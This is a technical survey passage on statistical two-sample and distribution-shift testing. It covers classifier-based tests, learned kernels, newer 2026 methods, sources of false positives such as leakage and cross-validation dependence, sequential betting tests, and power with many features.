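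power ≈ Φ( √N · SNR(h) − Φ⁻¹(1 − α) ), with SNR(h) = τ(h) / √( 2·Var_p[h] + 2·Var_q[h] )

so the best h has the largest signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Maximizing this ratio directly is awkward with standard software, but Kübler and colleagues proved that it isn't necessary. Multiplying h by a positive constant or adding a constant leaves the SNR unchanged, and once h has the best such scaling, its squared error in predicting the labels 0 and 1 is

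squared error = 1 / (2·(1 + SNR(h)²))

where the error is the mean squared error on the query sample plus the mean squared error on the reference sample. The smaller the error, the larger the SNR. A function that always outputs 1/2 has an error of 1/4 on each sample, 1/2 in total, and its SNR is 0.

The function with the smallest squared error is the ideal classifier's probability, f*(x) = q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), so the best witness is this probability rather than its logarithm or a yes-or-no answer. Training with the cross-entropy loss has the same target, so a user can train any classifier in the usual way and compare the average probabilities.

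In the replay example, the ideal classifier's SNR is about 0.63 with yes-or-no answers, 0.74 with probabilities and only 0.47 with logits. By the large-sample formula, probabilities need about a quarter fewer held-out points than accuracy for the same power, and logits need about 1.8 times as many as accuracy. Logits do badly because they have no upper limit. A pair of readings such as 1 and −1 contributes 8.2, and a few such pairs make the average vary widely. This may be why accuracy sometimes beat the mean logit on the Higgs data.

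This is consistent with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, under which adding up log ratios is optimal, because the lemma assumes the analyst knows p and can set the threshold from it. Under p, the log ratios in this example have a standard deviation of only 0.9. A permutation test with a fixed classifier sets its threshold from the pooled points, where the standard deviation is about 5.

Kübler and colleagues tested the theory on the image benchmark of Rabanser and colleagues, with 33 combinations of shift type and strength on each of two datasets. They let AutoGluon, a program that selects, tunes and combines models automatically, train for five minutes per test. The table gives the share of shifts detected at significance level 0.05. The first column of results is for an accuracy test with one fixed classifier design.

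| Images per sample | Fixed design, accuracy | Automated, yes-or-no output | Automated, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 500 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Using a classifier's probabilities worked better than using its yes-or-no answers at every sample size, though only barely with 10,000 images. At the smallest and largest sizes in the table, changing the classifier helped more than changing the statistic.

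Prior knowledge can help even more. Per-output KS tests on a pretrained image classifier's predictions detected 47% of the shifts with 50 images, more than any automated test in the study. But some shifts are harder to detect from such predictions than from raw pixels. With 10,000 images, Kübler and colleagues' automated test detected weak Gaussian noise in 80% of runs when trained on raw pixels and 3% when trained on the predictions.

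### Learned kernels

A kernel test can learn from data in the same way. Liu and colleagues split the data, train a kernel on one part, and run an ordinary MMD permutation test with that kernel on the other part. Their training objective again comes from a power formula. For a kernel k and large samples of n points each,

power ≈ Φ( √n·MMD²/σ − r/(√n·σ) )

where σ/√n is the approximate standard deviation of the MMD² estimate when p ≠ q, and r/n is the rejection threshold. The first term dominates as n grows, so the best kernel approximately maximizes

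J(k) = MMD²(p, q; k) / σ(k)

Maximizing MMD² alone would not work, since multiplying the kernel by 100 multiplies MMD² by 100 without changing the test.

The kernel itself contains a neural network φ, which turns each point into a list of learned features:

k(x, z) = [ (1 − ε)·κ(φ(x), φ(z)) + ε ] · g(x, z)

Here κ and g are Gaussian kernels and ε is a small positive number. This kernel can be sensitive to different directions in different regions, whereas a plain Gaussian kernel measures similarity the same way everywhere. Including g and ε ensures that MMD is zero only if p = q, even if φ has learned nothing useful. Users can also train simpler kernels with J, such as a Gaussian kernel with one weight per feature.

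A C2ST is almost a special case of this. Take a trained classifier and the kernel

k(x, z) = ¼ · 1{f(x) > ½} · 1{f(z) > ½}

which is ¼ if the classifier labels both points "query" and 0 otherwise. Let a be the probability that it labels a reference point "query" and b the same probability for a query point. The three averages in MMD² are then a²/4, b²/4 and ab/4, so MMD² = (b − a)²/4 and

MMD = |b − a| / 2 = |accuracy − ½|

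If the kernel is the product of the two logits, MMD is the absolute difference between the mean logits. A C2ST still differs from an MMD test in two ways. MMD ignores the sign, so an accuracy far below one half also counts as a difference, and a C2ST trains its classifier with cross-entropy instead of J. With either kernel, MMD can be zero even when p ≠ q, just as a classifier can stay at 50% accuracy on distributions that differ.

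A C2ST learns a complete function on the training data and only averages it on the held-out data. Training a deep kernel fixes the features φ, but MMD then finds the best function of those features on the held-out data. The MMD test takes more computation because it compares pairs of points.

Liu and colleagues measured power at level 0.05 on the Higgs data, on real handwritten digits against generated ones, and on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-10.1. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs, and CIFAR-10.1 is a later attempt to collect a new test set in the same way.

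| Comparison (points per sample) | C2ST, accuracy | C2ST, mean logit | MMD, tuned Gaussian kernel | MMD, deep kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs (3,000) | 0.257 | 0.399 | 0.376 | 0.403 |
| Higgs (5,000) | 0.592 | 0.447 | 0.659 | 0.699 |
| Digits (200) | 0.193 | 0.234 | 0.188 | 0.555 |
| Digits (400) | 0.646 | 0.706 | 0.363 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-10.1 (1,031) | 0.452 | 0.529 | 0.316 | 0.744 |

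The deep kernel had the highest power in every row. Its lead over the mean-logit C2ST was large on images but not statistically significant on the Higgs data.

To find the source of the gain, Liu and colleagues varied the kernel and the training objective separately and averaged power over four problems. The mean logit trained with cross-entropy had an average power of 0.658. Training the same logit for J raised this to 0.704, and switching to the deep kernel as well raised it to 0.761. The deep kernel trained with cross-entropy reached only 0.597, so the deep kernel helped only when trained for J.

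Liu and colleagues concluded that learning a kernel is often better than learning a single function, but *A Witness Two-Sample Test* (2021) reports that a one-dimensional witness trained for power can do better than a learned kernel. Kübler and colleagues' benchmark supports the witness. With 500 images, their default test detected 62% of shifts and the deep kernel detected 48%. But they used automated model selection for the witness and a fixed network for the kernel. Their proof that ordinary training suffices doesn't conflict with the gains from training for J. The proof concerns the best possible function, found with unlimited data, whereas a network trained on a few hundred points may reach a better compromise if it optimizes power directly.

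### Tests from 2026: projections, flows and paths

Three tests from 2026 learn the witness in new ways. Hu and Lin (2026), in *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests*, base theirs on the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance also equals the largest value of τ(h) among functions h whose slope never exceeds 1. Hu and Lin first search the training data for a few directions along which the samples differ most, then train a network on the data projected onto those directions. They repeat this for several numbers of directions and degrees of sparsity and take the largest standardized result. A formula gives the null distribution of that result, so the test needs no shuffling.

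In one simulation with 500 features and 250 points per sample, 60 features became correlated while every marginal distribution stayed the same. Hu and Lin's test detected the change every time, and an earlier kernel witness test had a power of 0.984. MMD did no better than chance with either a standard kernel (power 0.048) or a deep kernel (0.062). The simulation did not include a C2ST, so it does not show how a domain classifier would have done.

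*Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) borrows from flow matching, a method for training image generators. Draw a reference point X and a query point Y at random, and let Z be a point on the line between them, a fraction t of the way from X to Y or, with equal probability, from Y to X. If p = q, X and Y are interchangeable, so the average displacement Y − X is zero for every Z and t. Wang and colleagues proved the converse, that p = q if this average is always zero. They train a network h to predict the displacement from Z and t, and their statistic measures how well its predictions line up with the true displacements of held-out pairs. For more power, they can train h to maximize the SNR of this statistic instead.

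The table shows the power, in per cent at level 0.05, of tests comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10.1 and with the output of four image generators. The generator comparisons used 1,000 images per sample. MMD-FUSE combines many kernels and doesn't split the data.

| Test | CIFAR-10.1 | ScoreSDE | Rectified flow | MeanFlow | StyleGAN-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-flow, trained for SNR | 99.5 | 32.3 | 40.3 | 59.6 | 36.3 |
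| MMD-FUSE | 94.0 | 17.0 | 27.0 | 79.0 | 18.0 |
| MMD, deep kernel | 83.3 | 9.1 | 8.2 | 28.1 | 14.7 |
| Automated witness | 78.4 | 11.4 | 9.1 | 16.1 | 26.8 |
| C2ST, mean logit | 43.3 | 8.0 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 14.2 |
| C2ST, accuracy | 40.1 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 8.1 | 12.6 |

On three of the four generators, the accuracy C2ST rejected barely more often than the 5% expected when nothing has changed. The zero-flow test did far better, but on MeanFlow it did worse than MMD-FUSE, which can use all the data for testing. Training for SNR helped greatly on the generated images. However, plain training to predict the displacement worked better on a mixture of normal distributions with many irrelevant features, so optimizing power directly is not always better.

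English, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference*, train two networks, one on each sample, to remove noise from data. They add noise to a held-out point, reconstruct it with both networks, and score the point by the difference between the two squared errors. A point from the reference sample should be easier to reconstruct for the network trained on reference data. The test compares the average scores of the two samples and shuffles the labels to find the p-value. With ideal networks and suitable weights for the different noise levels, the statistic measures the Jeffreys divergence between slightly blurred versions of p and q. The mean logit difference of an ideal classifier measures the same divergence without the blurring.

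The route affected the power of the test considerably in their experiments. One experiment compared images of the digit 3 with a sample in which 10% of the images were of the digit 8. With 200 images per sample for training and 200 for testing, the best version of their test had a power of 0.668, the automated witness 0.416, the mean-logit C2ST 0.120 and the accuracy C2ST 0.084. Another experiment used ten features and changed only the correlation between two of them, in opposite directions in the two halves of a mixture. With 1,000 points for training and 1,000 for testing, the best version had a power of 0.684, the mean-logit C2ST 0.456 and the accuracy C2ST 0.296.

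However, English and colleagues report four versions, and which one is best depends on the problem. On the mixture, the weakest version had less power than the best older test at all three sample sizes. A user has to choose a version before seeing the results, so they can't count on getting the power of the best one.

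## False positives and how to prevent them

The binomial null distribution of a C2ST holds only if the held-out points are independent and were not used in training. Either condition is easy to break by accident, and a test with a nominal level of 5% can then have a false positive rate of 10%, 25% or even 65%.

### Accuracy on the training data

A classifier can be 100% accurate on its own training points even when p = q. A linear classifier with weights w and constant b predicts "query" when w·x + b is positive. It gets all 2n training points right if w·x + b is 1 for every query point and −1 for every reference point. These are 2n equations in d + 1 unknowns, and for continuous data they have a solution whenever d + 1 ≥ 2n. So 199 features are enough to separate two samples of pure noise with 100 points each. Even with 99 features, a perfect linear rule exists half the time if the labels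 are random coin tosses. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier needs only one feature, because every training point is its own nearest neighbour.

Höfling and Tibshirani (2008), in *A Study of Pre-Validation*, show how misleading it can be to test a model on its training data. They examined whether measurements of 4,918 genes improved on the usual clinical predictions of survival for 78 breast cancer patients. The p-value was 0.00005 when they trained a penalised logistic regression and tested it on the same patients, but 0.135 when each prediction came from a model trained on other patients.

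Training accuracy is a valid statistic in a permutation test that retrains the classifier after every shuffle, but it is often useless. If the classifier perfectly separates both the real samples and every shuffled pair, the p-value is 1. In some of Höfling and Tibshirani's simulations with 1,000 genes, this kind of test detected real effects at a rate below its false-positive rate. Jiménez-Mesa, Suckling and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Learning in Current Neuroimaging* that neural networks can have the same problem, since they can fit randomly shuffled labels.

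### What a held-out set requires

Testing the classifier on held-out points prevents false positives from overfitting, because accidental patterns in the training points do not recur in new ones. The user must fix the classifier, its cutoff and the statistic before looking at the held-out labels. Preprocessing that ignores the labels, such as rescaling the pooled data, does no harm, because if p = q the labels are still random whatever the features are.

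The user also needs the right chance level, which is not 50% when the held-out samples have unequal sizes. If a share π of the held-out points are query points and the classifier labels a share r of all points "query", its expected accuracy under the null hypothesis is

πr + (1 − π)(1 − r)

When π = 0.1, the accuracy expected without any shift is 90% for a classifier that always answers "reference" (r = 0) but 74% for one with r = 0.2. Comparing every classifier's accuracy with 90% would be safe but would reduce the test's power.

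Hediger and colleagues avoid this by averaging the two samples' error rates, because that average has mean 1/2 under the null hypothesis for every r. Its standard deviation still depends on the two sample sizes. For a classifier that answers "query" half the time, it is 0.035 with 100 held-out points from each sample and 0.059 with 20 from one and 180 from the other. A simple way to get the p-value is to keep the trained classifier and shuffle only the held-out labels, which requires no retraining and works for any statistic.

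### Cross-validation

The classifiers in a cross-validation share most of their training data, so their predictions are not independent coin tosses.

Höfling and Tibshirani measured the effect in simulations with 1,000 pure-noise features. In each training set, they picked the ten features that correlated most with the group label and trained a linear classifier on them. They entered the cross-validated predictions into a logistic regression with one other predictor and applied the standard test to the predictions' coefficient. The table gives false-positive rates from 100,000 repetitions per row.

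| Points in total | Folds | Rate at level 5% | Rate at level 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 10 | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| 40 | 5 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| 40 | 10 | 10.6% | 3.6% |
| 80 | 5 | 7.1% | 1.9% |
| 80 | 10 | 12.6% | 5.3% |

This was a regression test, not an accuracy-based C2ST, so the exact rates may not carry over, but the dependence has the same source. More data does not always remove it. For linear regression on d noise features with leave-one-out predictions, Höfling and Tibshirani proved that the t-statistic approaches (C − d)/√C as the sample grows, where C is chi-squared with d degrees of freedom. With five features, this limit exceeds the usual one-sided 5% cutoff about 6.8% of the time.

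Cross-validation can also push accuracy below one half. Suppose a classifier is tested on 50 reference and 50 query points, leaving one out at a time, and always predicts the more common label among the remaining 99. The held-out point's sample has 49 points left and the other sample has 50, so every prediction is wrong and the accuracy is 0%.

Repeating the cross-validation with new random folds and counting all the predictions makes false positives more likely. An accuracy of 55% on 100 points is one standard deviation above chance. Ten repetitions give 1,000 predictions, and a binomial test that treats them as independent puts the same 55% at 3.2 standard deviations above chance, although there is no new data. *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* reports this problem in simulated brain scans. A binomial test that counted each of 15 blocks of scans once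 was too cautious and never rejected the null hypothesis in 1,000 datasets without an effect. Counting ten repeated tests of every block greatly overstated significance.

The remedy for false positives is a permutation test that repeats the whole procedure, including feature selection, tuning and all folds, after each shuffle. With 999 shuffles and ten folds, this requires 9,990 extra training runs. In Höfling and Tibshirani's simulations, the permutation test brought the false-positive rate back to the nominal level. Its power was usually close to that of the standard test with a corrected cutoff.

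Gorriz, Martin Clemente and colleagues (2024), in *Is K-fold Cross Validation the Best Model Selection Method for Machine Learning?*, argue that permutation does not solve the problem. They shuffled the labels of a single small sample many times and found that the accuracies were not centred on 50%. This is a good reason not to compare a cross-validated accuracy with 50%, but it does not invalidate the permutation test, which compares the original accuracy with shuffled accuracies from the same pooled points. If the data are exchangeable, any such offset affects both equally. Their concern about mixing data from different sources is more serious, because such data may not be exchangeable.

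### Choosing a classifier on the test data

Suppose a user tries 20 classifiers on the same 200 held-out points and reports the best one. If p = q and the classifiers' errors are independent, the best accuracy averages 56.6%, above the 55.8% needed to reject at level 0.05, and the chance of a false positive is about 64%. Classifiers trained on the same data make similar errors, which lowers that chance, but the user seldom knows by how much.

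Using the labels to choose features before splitting the data also raises the false positive rate. Höfling and Tibshirani therefore selected genes again in every training set. Cross-validating within the training set is a safe way to make such choices. A user who has already compared k classifiers on the held-out data can still apply a Bonferroni correction by testing each at level α/k, provided that k includes any discarded classifiers.

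### Duplicates and grouped records

Duplicates are a less obvious way for test data to enter training. Suppose 40 of 200 held-out points have an exact copy, with the same label, in the training set. A nearest-neighbour classifier gets these 40 right and about half of the other 160, so its accuracy is about 60%. The test then rejects about nine times in ten even though p = q. Removing duplicates before the split prevents this.

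Records from the same person or machine cause a similar problem even when they aren't identical. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* gives an example with two healthy people, who walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease, who walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person contributes ten records. If a random split puts some of each person's records in the training set, a classifier can learn the four speeds and reach 100% accuracy. If all of a person's records stay on the same side of the split, accuracy is about 50%. *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram*, a large study of real recordings, also found that splitting by record could significantly inflate performance.

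Splitting by person or machine keeps the test data out of training, but the test must also count groups instead of records. Suppose the held-out set contains 20 machines with ten records each, and the classifier's correctness on any two records from the same machine has a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the accuracy is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times the binomial value, and a binomial test at the 5% level would reject about 24% of the time when there is no shift.

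A permutation test can account for this by shuffling the labels of whole groups. In a study of pain after surgery, *Multivariate decoding of cerebral blood flow measures in a clinical model* left out all scans from one person at a time, permuted the labels at the level of people, and reran the entire cross-validation 1,000 times. With few groups, the p-value from such a test cannot be very small. The walking example has four people, and there are only six ways to divide them into two pairs with different labels, so its p-value cannot be below 1/6.

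Neither step helps if group and label are confounded. If all reference data come from one machine and all query data from another, the test cannot distinguish a difference between the machines from a change in operating conditions. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* raises this problem about splitting by person.

### Time-ordered data

Neighbouring readings resemble each other, as Kulinski and colleagues also found in their time-series data. A random split therefore lets the classifier succeed by learning which readings belong to which stretch of time.

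Shuffling individual labels does not prevent false positives when readings depend on earlier ones, because the shuffled samples lose that dependence. Suppose each reading equals 0.9 times the previous one plus independent noise. The average of a long stretch then has about 19 times the variance it would have if the readings were independent. An ordinary two-sided permutation test at level 5% that compares the means of two such stretches would reject about 65% of the time, even if the process had not changed.

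Block resampling reduces false positives caused by correlation between nearby readings. The user cuts the series into blocks much longer than the time over which readings stay correlated, assigns whole blocks to training or testing, and leaves a gap wherever a training block meets a test block. To compute the p-value, the user shuffles the labels of whole blocks instead of single readings. The result is only approximately valid, because neighbouring blocks are still slightly dependent and a slow trend makes them differ systematically. Longer blocks are less dependent, but there are fewer of them to shuffle. With three blocks per sample, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05.

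### Testing a stream repeatedly

A monitoring system usually tests more than once. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (Xu, Liu and Sutherland, 2026) describes a drug trial in which researchers test 100 participants, find nothing, and test again a month later with 200. If the second test rejects, its p-value is no longer valid, because the researchers gave themselves two chances. For a standard two-sided test of a mean at level 5%, repeated at equal intervals on accumulating data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8% with two tests, 14% with five and 32% with fifty. A Bonferroni correction works if the number of tests is known in advance, but a data stream may have no planned end.

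A sequential test keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below α, however often the user checks the results. Many recent sequential tests treat testing as betting, where an imaginary gambler bets on the next data point at odds that are fair if p = q, so a large profit is evidence against the null hypothesis. *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2023) turns the C2ST into such a game, in which the data arrive one point at a time and each point is equally likely to come from either sample.

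1. Start with a wealth of 1 and an untrained classifier.
2. Choose a fraction λ of the wealth to bet, using past data only.
3. Let the classifier predict which sample the next point came from, and multiply the wealth by 1 + λ if it is right or by 1 − λ if it is wrong.
4. Reject p = q and stop if the wealth has reached 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.
5. Otherwise add the point to the training data, update the classifier and return to step 2.

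If p = q, the prediction is right half the time, and the expected multiplier is ½(1 + λ) + ½(1 − λ) = 1. The gambler can't expect a profit, whatever the classifier and the bets. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the probability of the wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20. A gambler who quits on reaching 20 has an average final wealth of at most 1, the starting value, so they can reach 20 at most one time in twenty. Each data point is used first for testing and then for training, so none needs to be set aside.

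For the two replayed sensors, a simple rule based on the difference between the readings is right 75% of the time. Suppose the gambler uses it and always bets half their wealth. Each correct prediction multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and each wrong one by 0.5. After 18 correct and 6 wrong predictions it is

1.5¹⁸ × 0.5⁶ ≈ 23.1

and the test rejects. If the classifier has to learn the rule first, it takes longer.

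The size of the bets affects the test's power. With a classifier that is right 55% of the time, betting half the wealth loses money in the long run, because the average logarithm of the multiplier is 0.55·log 1.5 + 0.45·log 0.5 ≈ −0.089. The best fraction to bet is 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0.1 here, and the wealth then takes about 600 data points to reach 20. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore adjust the fraction λ as the game goes on. They also propose a version whose payoff depends on the classifier's confidence.

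Earlier sequential classifier tests in effect bet everything on the classifier's probabilities. Examples are Lhéritier and Cazals's 2018 test, which *Advanced Tutorial* (2025) explains, and the test in *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2022). This is the best strategy for an ideal classifier, but if a trained classifier gives a query point only a 1% probability of being a query point, the wealth falls to 2% of its previous value. Xu and colleagues improve the choice of λ in kernel-based betting tests. Many existing rules base λ on the profits of past rounds, when the witness function was less accurate. Xu and colleagues instead estimate how well the current witness function would do by leaving out one past observation at a time.

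Ramdas (2026), in *Log-optimal two-sample testing by betting*, works out how fast wealth can grow. In each round the gambler receives one reference point x and one query point z. If f is the classifier's probability of "query", the wealth is multiplied by

4·(1 − f(x))·f(z)

For example, if f(x) = 0.3 and f(z) = 0.8, the multiplier is 2.24. If p = q, both points have the same average score a, and the expected multiplier is 4a(1 − a), which is never above 1. The multiplier is therefore an e-value, a non-negative number whose average under the null hypothesis is at most 1. Multiplying the e-values from successive rounds gives the gambler's wealth. Ramdas proved that no valid betting test for independent pairs has a higher long-run growth rate than this one does with the ideal classifier, and constructed a test that eventually reaches this rate for any p and q.

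One of Ramdas's simulations shifted the mean of a normal query distribution by one standard deviation. At the best possible growth rate, the wealth reaches 20 after about 13 pairs. A kernel logistic regression that had to learn from scratch needed 37.7 pairs on average, compared with 52.8 for an existing MMD betting test. The regression beat the MMD test in six of seven settings, but when Ramdas let the MMD test bet up to its full wealth, it stopped sooner than the regression in three of the seven. When the two distributions were equal, each method gave between 0 and 47 false alarms in 1,000 runs of 1,000 pairs, within the 5% limit, and the regression gave 5 to 13.

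A test that lets the user stop at any time can have much less power than one with a fixed sample size. Ramdas compared two ways of using the same statistic on a fixed number of coin tosses, with differences so small that a standard test has a power of about 52%. With 6,400 tosses per sample, an exact permutation test rejected in 51.6% of runs and the betting threshold in 0.3%. A user who will test only once, at a sample size fixed in advance, is better off with the permutation test.

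Betting tests also allow some dependence over time. They control false positives as long as the next reference point and the next query point have the same distribution, given everything seen so far. Two live streams that drift together can meet this condition, but a fixed archive and a live stream often can't, because the last few readings help predict the next query reading but not a random draw from the archive.

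### Differences too small to matter

A test can also be valid and still reject too often for its user's purposes. As Friedman pointed out, with enough data, a test will detect even a trivial difference. Lowering α only increases the amount of data this takes. A better solution is to change the null hypothesis from "no difference" to "a difference of at most δ".

If the total variation distance is at most δ, no classifier can have a true accuracy above (1 + δ)/2. To detect only differences larger than δ = 0.05, test whether accuracy is significantly above 52.5% instead of 50%. An accuracy of 51% on 20,000 held-out points is significantly above 50%, but it is not evidence of a difference larger than δ. An accuracy of 55% would be enough, since it puts the total variation distance above 0.088 with 95% confidence.

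*Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* does this with the AUC. Its measure of difference is the best AUC that any classifier could reach, minus 1/2. This lies between half the total variation distance and the full distance. Let T be the estimated AUC and s its standard error. At level 0.05, the test rejects when

T − ½ − δ > 1.645·s

The user does not have to choose δ beforehand. The smallest δ that the test does not reject, T − ½ − 1.645·s (or zero if this is negative), is a 95% lower confidence bound on the difference. An AUC of 0.56 with a standard error of 0.01 gives a bound of about 0.044. If the classifier is poor, the bound can be far below the true difference, so a small bound does not prove that the difference is small.

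The procedure uses cross-fitting so that all the data can be used for both learning and testing, and it gets the standard error from a formula instead of from shuffles. The formula holds if the classifier is stable, meaning that replacing one of its n training points changes its predictions by slightly less than the order of 1/√n. Most of the randomness in T then comes from the points being scored and not from the training. Höfling and Tibshirani's procedure, which picked ten of 1,000 noise features, is plausibly unstable, since replacing a single point can change which features it picks.

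The proof also assumes that the classifier's outputs stay spread out. This is hard to satisfy when p = q, because a classifier that learns well then gives almost the same output everywhere, and small changes in the training data can reorder the points. A permutation test with retraining is therefore safer for testing exact equality.

Experiments on cross-fitting used a special two-sample problem, in which one sample contains data points with their true labels and the other contains the same points with labels drawn from a model's predicted probabilities. In simulations with 200 features and no difference between the samples, the false-positive rates at level 5% were 4.8%, 5.2% and 3.6% with 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 points. With a real difference, cross-fitting had more power than a single split at all three sizes. On images of handwritten digits, a random forest and XGBoost, a method that combines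 many decision trees, both predicted 95% of the labels correctly. But the lower bound on the difference was 0.12 for the random forest and 0.014 for XGBoost, so the random forest's probabilities were demonstrably further from the truth. The low bound for XGBoost is weaker evidence of a good fit, because the classifier that looked for differences was also XGBoost and may have missed the same patterns.

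## Power in high dimensions

A test can hold its false-positive rate at 5% with any number of features, but with many features its power may be little more than 5%. Its power depends on how many features the shift affects and on whether the user can reduce the data to a few informative numbers before testing.

### Two normal distributions with different means

Theory gives a formula for the power of a C2ST that includes the number of features in one case, where the reference and query distributions are normal with the same known covariance and differ only in their means. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman analysed this case in a 2016 draft of *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing*. The version published in 2021, with Ilmun Kim as first author, gave full proofs and changed an important constant.

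Because the covariance is known, the user can rescale the data so that all features are independent and have variance 1. Let Ψ be the distance between the two means after this rescaling. The classifier is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which in this setting averages the training points of each sample and assigns a new point to the nearer average. If LDA used the true means instead of these estimates, its accuracy would be Φ(Ψ/2), or 59.9% for Ψ = 0.5.

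1. Half of each sample, n/2 points, goes into training. The difference between the two training averages is the true difference plus a random error with variance 4/n in each feature. Over d features, the squared length of this error is about 4d/n.
2. The error turns the classifier away from the right direction and lowers its true accuracy to about Φ( Ψ² / (2√(Ψ² + 4d/n)) ).
3. When Ψ² is much smaller than 4d/n, this accuracy is about 1/2 + ε, with ε = Ψ²√n / (4√(2πd)).
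4. The other n points, n/2 from each sample, form the held-out set. Under the null hypothesis, accuracy on them has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n).

Dividing ε by this standard deviation gives

power of LDA accuracy ≈ Φ( nΨ²/√(8πd) − z )

where z is 1.645 for a test at level 0.05. The highest power that any test can guarantee against all mean differences of length Ψ is

best possible power ≈ Φ( nΨ²/√(8d) − z )

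Hotelling's test, which measures the distance between the two sample means, reaches this limit when the covariance is known. In both formulas, the required n is proportional to √d/Ψ², so with Ψ fixed, a hundred times as many features require ten times as much data. The accuracy test needs √π ≈ 1.77 times as much data as Hotelling's test. With 10,000 features, Ψ = 0.5 and a desired power of 0.8, the accuracy test needs about 5,000 points per sample and Hotelling's test about 2,800.

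The 2016 draft had √(16πd) instead of √(8πd) because it used 1/(2n) for the variance of the held-out accuracy, which is twice the correct value. With √(16πd), the ratio is 2.5 and the requirement is about 7,100 points.

The factor of 1.77 is the product of √2 ≈ 1.41 from splitting the data and √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 from reducing each held-out score to right or wrong. A test that compares the average scores of the held-out samples avoids the second factor and needs about 4,000 points. An even split is best for LDA accuracy, and using 80% of the data for training would raise the number of points needed by a quarter.

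With 5,000 points per sample, the classifier's true accuracy is only about 51.7%, yet the test detects the shift four times in five. The same procedure would need about 53,000 points per sample to get halfway from 50% to the ideal 59.9%. Detecting a difference can therefore take far less data than learning to classify well. A domain classifier that barely beats chance may be good evidence of a shift, but its estimate of the shift's direction is poor.

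Users rarely know the covariance, and with 10,000 features it has about 50 million distinct entries to estimate. Hotelling's test with an estimated covariance remains optimal when there are far fewer features than points. It loses much of its power when the two numbers are comparable, and the user cannot compute it when there are more features than points. A common solution is to estimate only the variances and ignore the correlations. Naive Bayes, the classifier that does this, again needs 1.77 times as much data as the corresponding test of means.

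Kim and coauthors checked the formulas by simulation with 200 features and 200 points per sample, and the observed power nearly matched the predictions. They also extended the theory to distributions with heavier tails, where a test based on accuracy has more power. For Student's t-distributions with just over four degrees of freedom, the test needs about a quarter less data than for normal distributions with the same covariance. One likely reason is that an extreme point counts as only one correct or incorrect classification, however far out it lies.

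### Sparse and dense shifts

The two power formulas depend on the length of the mean shift but not its direction. If the features are independent, moving one of them by half a standard deviation gives Ψ = 0.5, and so does moving all 10,000 by 0.005 standard deviations each. Hotelling's test therefore has the same power against both shifts, and so does LDA accuracy.

Suppose the user instead tests the mean of each feature separately, using two-sided tests with a Bonferroni correction. If the whole shift is in one feature, about 235 points per sample are enough for a power of 0.8, or about 220 if the user knows whether the mean rose or fell. If the shift is spread evenly, the same two-sided procedure needs about 75,000 points per sample because each feature changes so little.

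| Test (points per sample for power 0.8) | Shift in one feature | Shift spread over 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tests with Bonferroni correction | 235 | 75,000 |
| Hotelling's test, known covariance | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| LDA accuracy, known covariance | 5,000 | 5,000 |

With 2,800 points, the separate tests detect the evenly spread shift only about 7% of the time. They do better than Hotelling's test when the shift is divided equally among fewer than about 47 of the 10,000 features, and worse when it involves more.

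No test can have the highest power in both columns. Hotelling's test has more power than any other test at the same level when power is averaged over all directions of a shift of length Ψ, so a test with more power in some directions must have less in others. Testing each feature separately concentrates power on the d directions in which only one feature changes. This works well for a plant in which one sensor fails at a time, but poorly for a slow temperature change that slightly shifts every sensor's readings.

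Kim and colleagues recommend a specialised test when data are scarce and the user can say precisely what kind of difference matters. They recommend a flexible classifier when data are plentiful and highly structured, such as photographs, and the difference is hard to describe beforehand. They base this advice partly on intuition and experiments, since their power formulas cover only linear classifiers.

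### Sparse logistic regression

A linear classifier can also exploit a shift that involves few features. Das, Das and Dutta (2026), in *Fast high-dimensional mean testing via logistic regression*, do this with the Lasso, a penalty that sets most of a regression's coefficients to exactly zero.

1. Fit a logistic regression with the Lasso penalty to the pooled data, with the sample label as the outcome. Make the penalty large enough that it would almost always remove every feature if the means were equal.
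2. Refit the regression without a penalty on the features that remain, and set all other coefficients to zero.
3. Multiply the coefficients by the square root of the total number of points, and add a little normally distributed noise to each one.
4. Reject if the largest result, ignoring signs, exceeds a threshold that the noise alone would exceed with probability α.

The noise gives the test the right level. If the Lasso removes every feature, only the noise is left, and the test rejects 5% of the time by chance. If the Lasso keeps any feature, that feature's coefficient is usually large enough for the test to reject. The test's power therefore depends almost entirely on whether the Lasso keeps a feature. With standardized features, the Lasso keeps at least one exactly when the largest standardized difference in means exceeds a limit set by the penalty. This criterion is close to that of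 separate tests with a Bonferroni correction.

Das and colleagues proved that the test detects shifts reliably once every nonzero coefficient exceeds a constant times √(log d / n), provided few coefficients are nonzero and several conditions on the correlations hold. They also proved that, for normal distributions, no test can reliably detect all such shifts when the coefficients are smaller than another constant times this quantity. Because the necessary sample size grows with log d, going from 5,000 to 5 million features requires only about 1.8 times as much data. Under the √d rule for Hotelling's test, it requires about 32 times as much.

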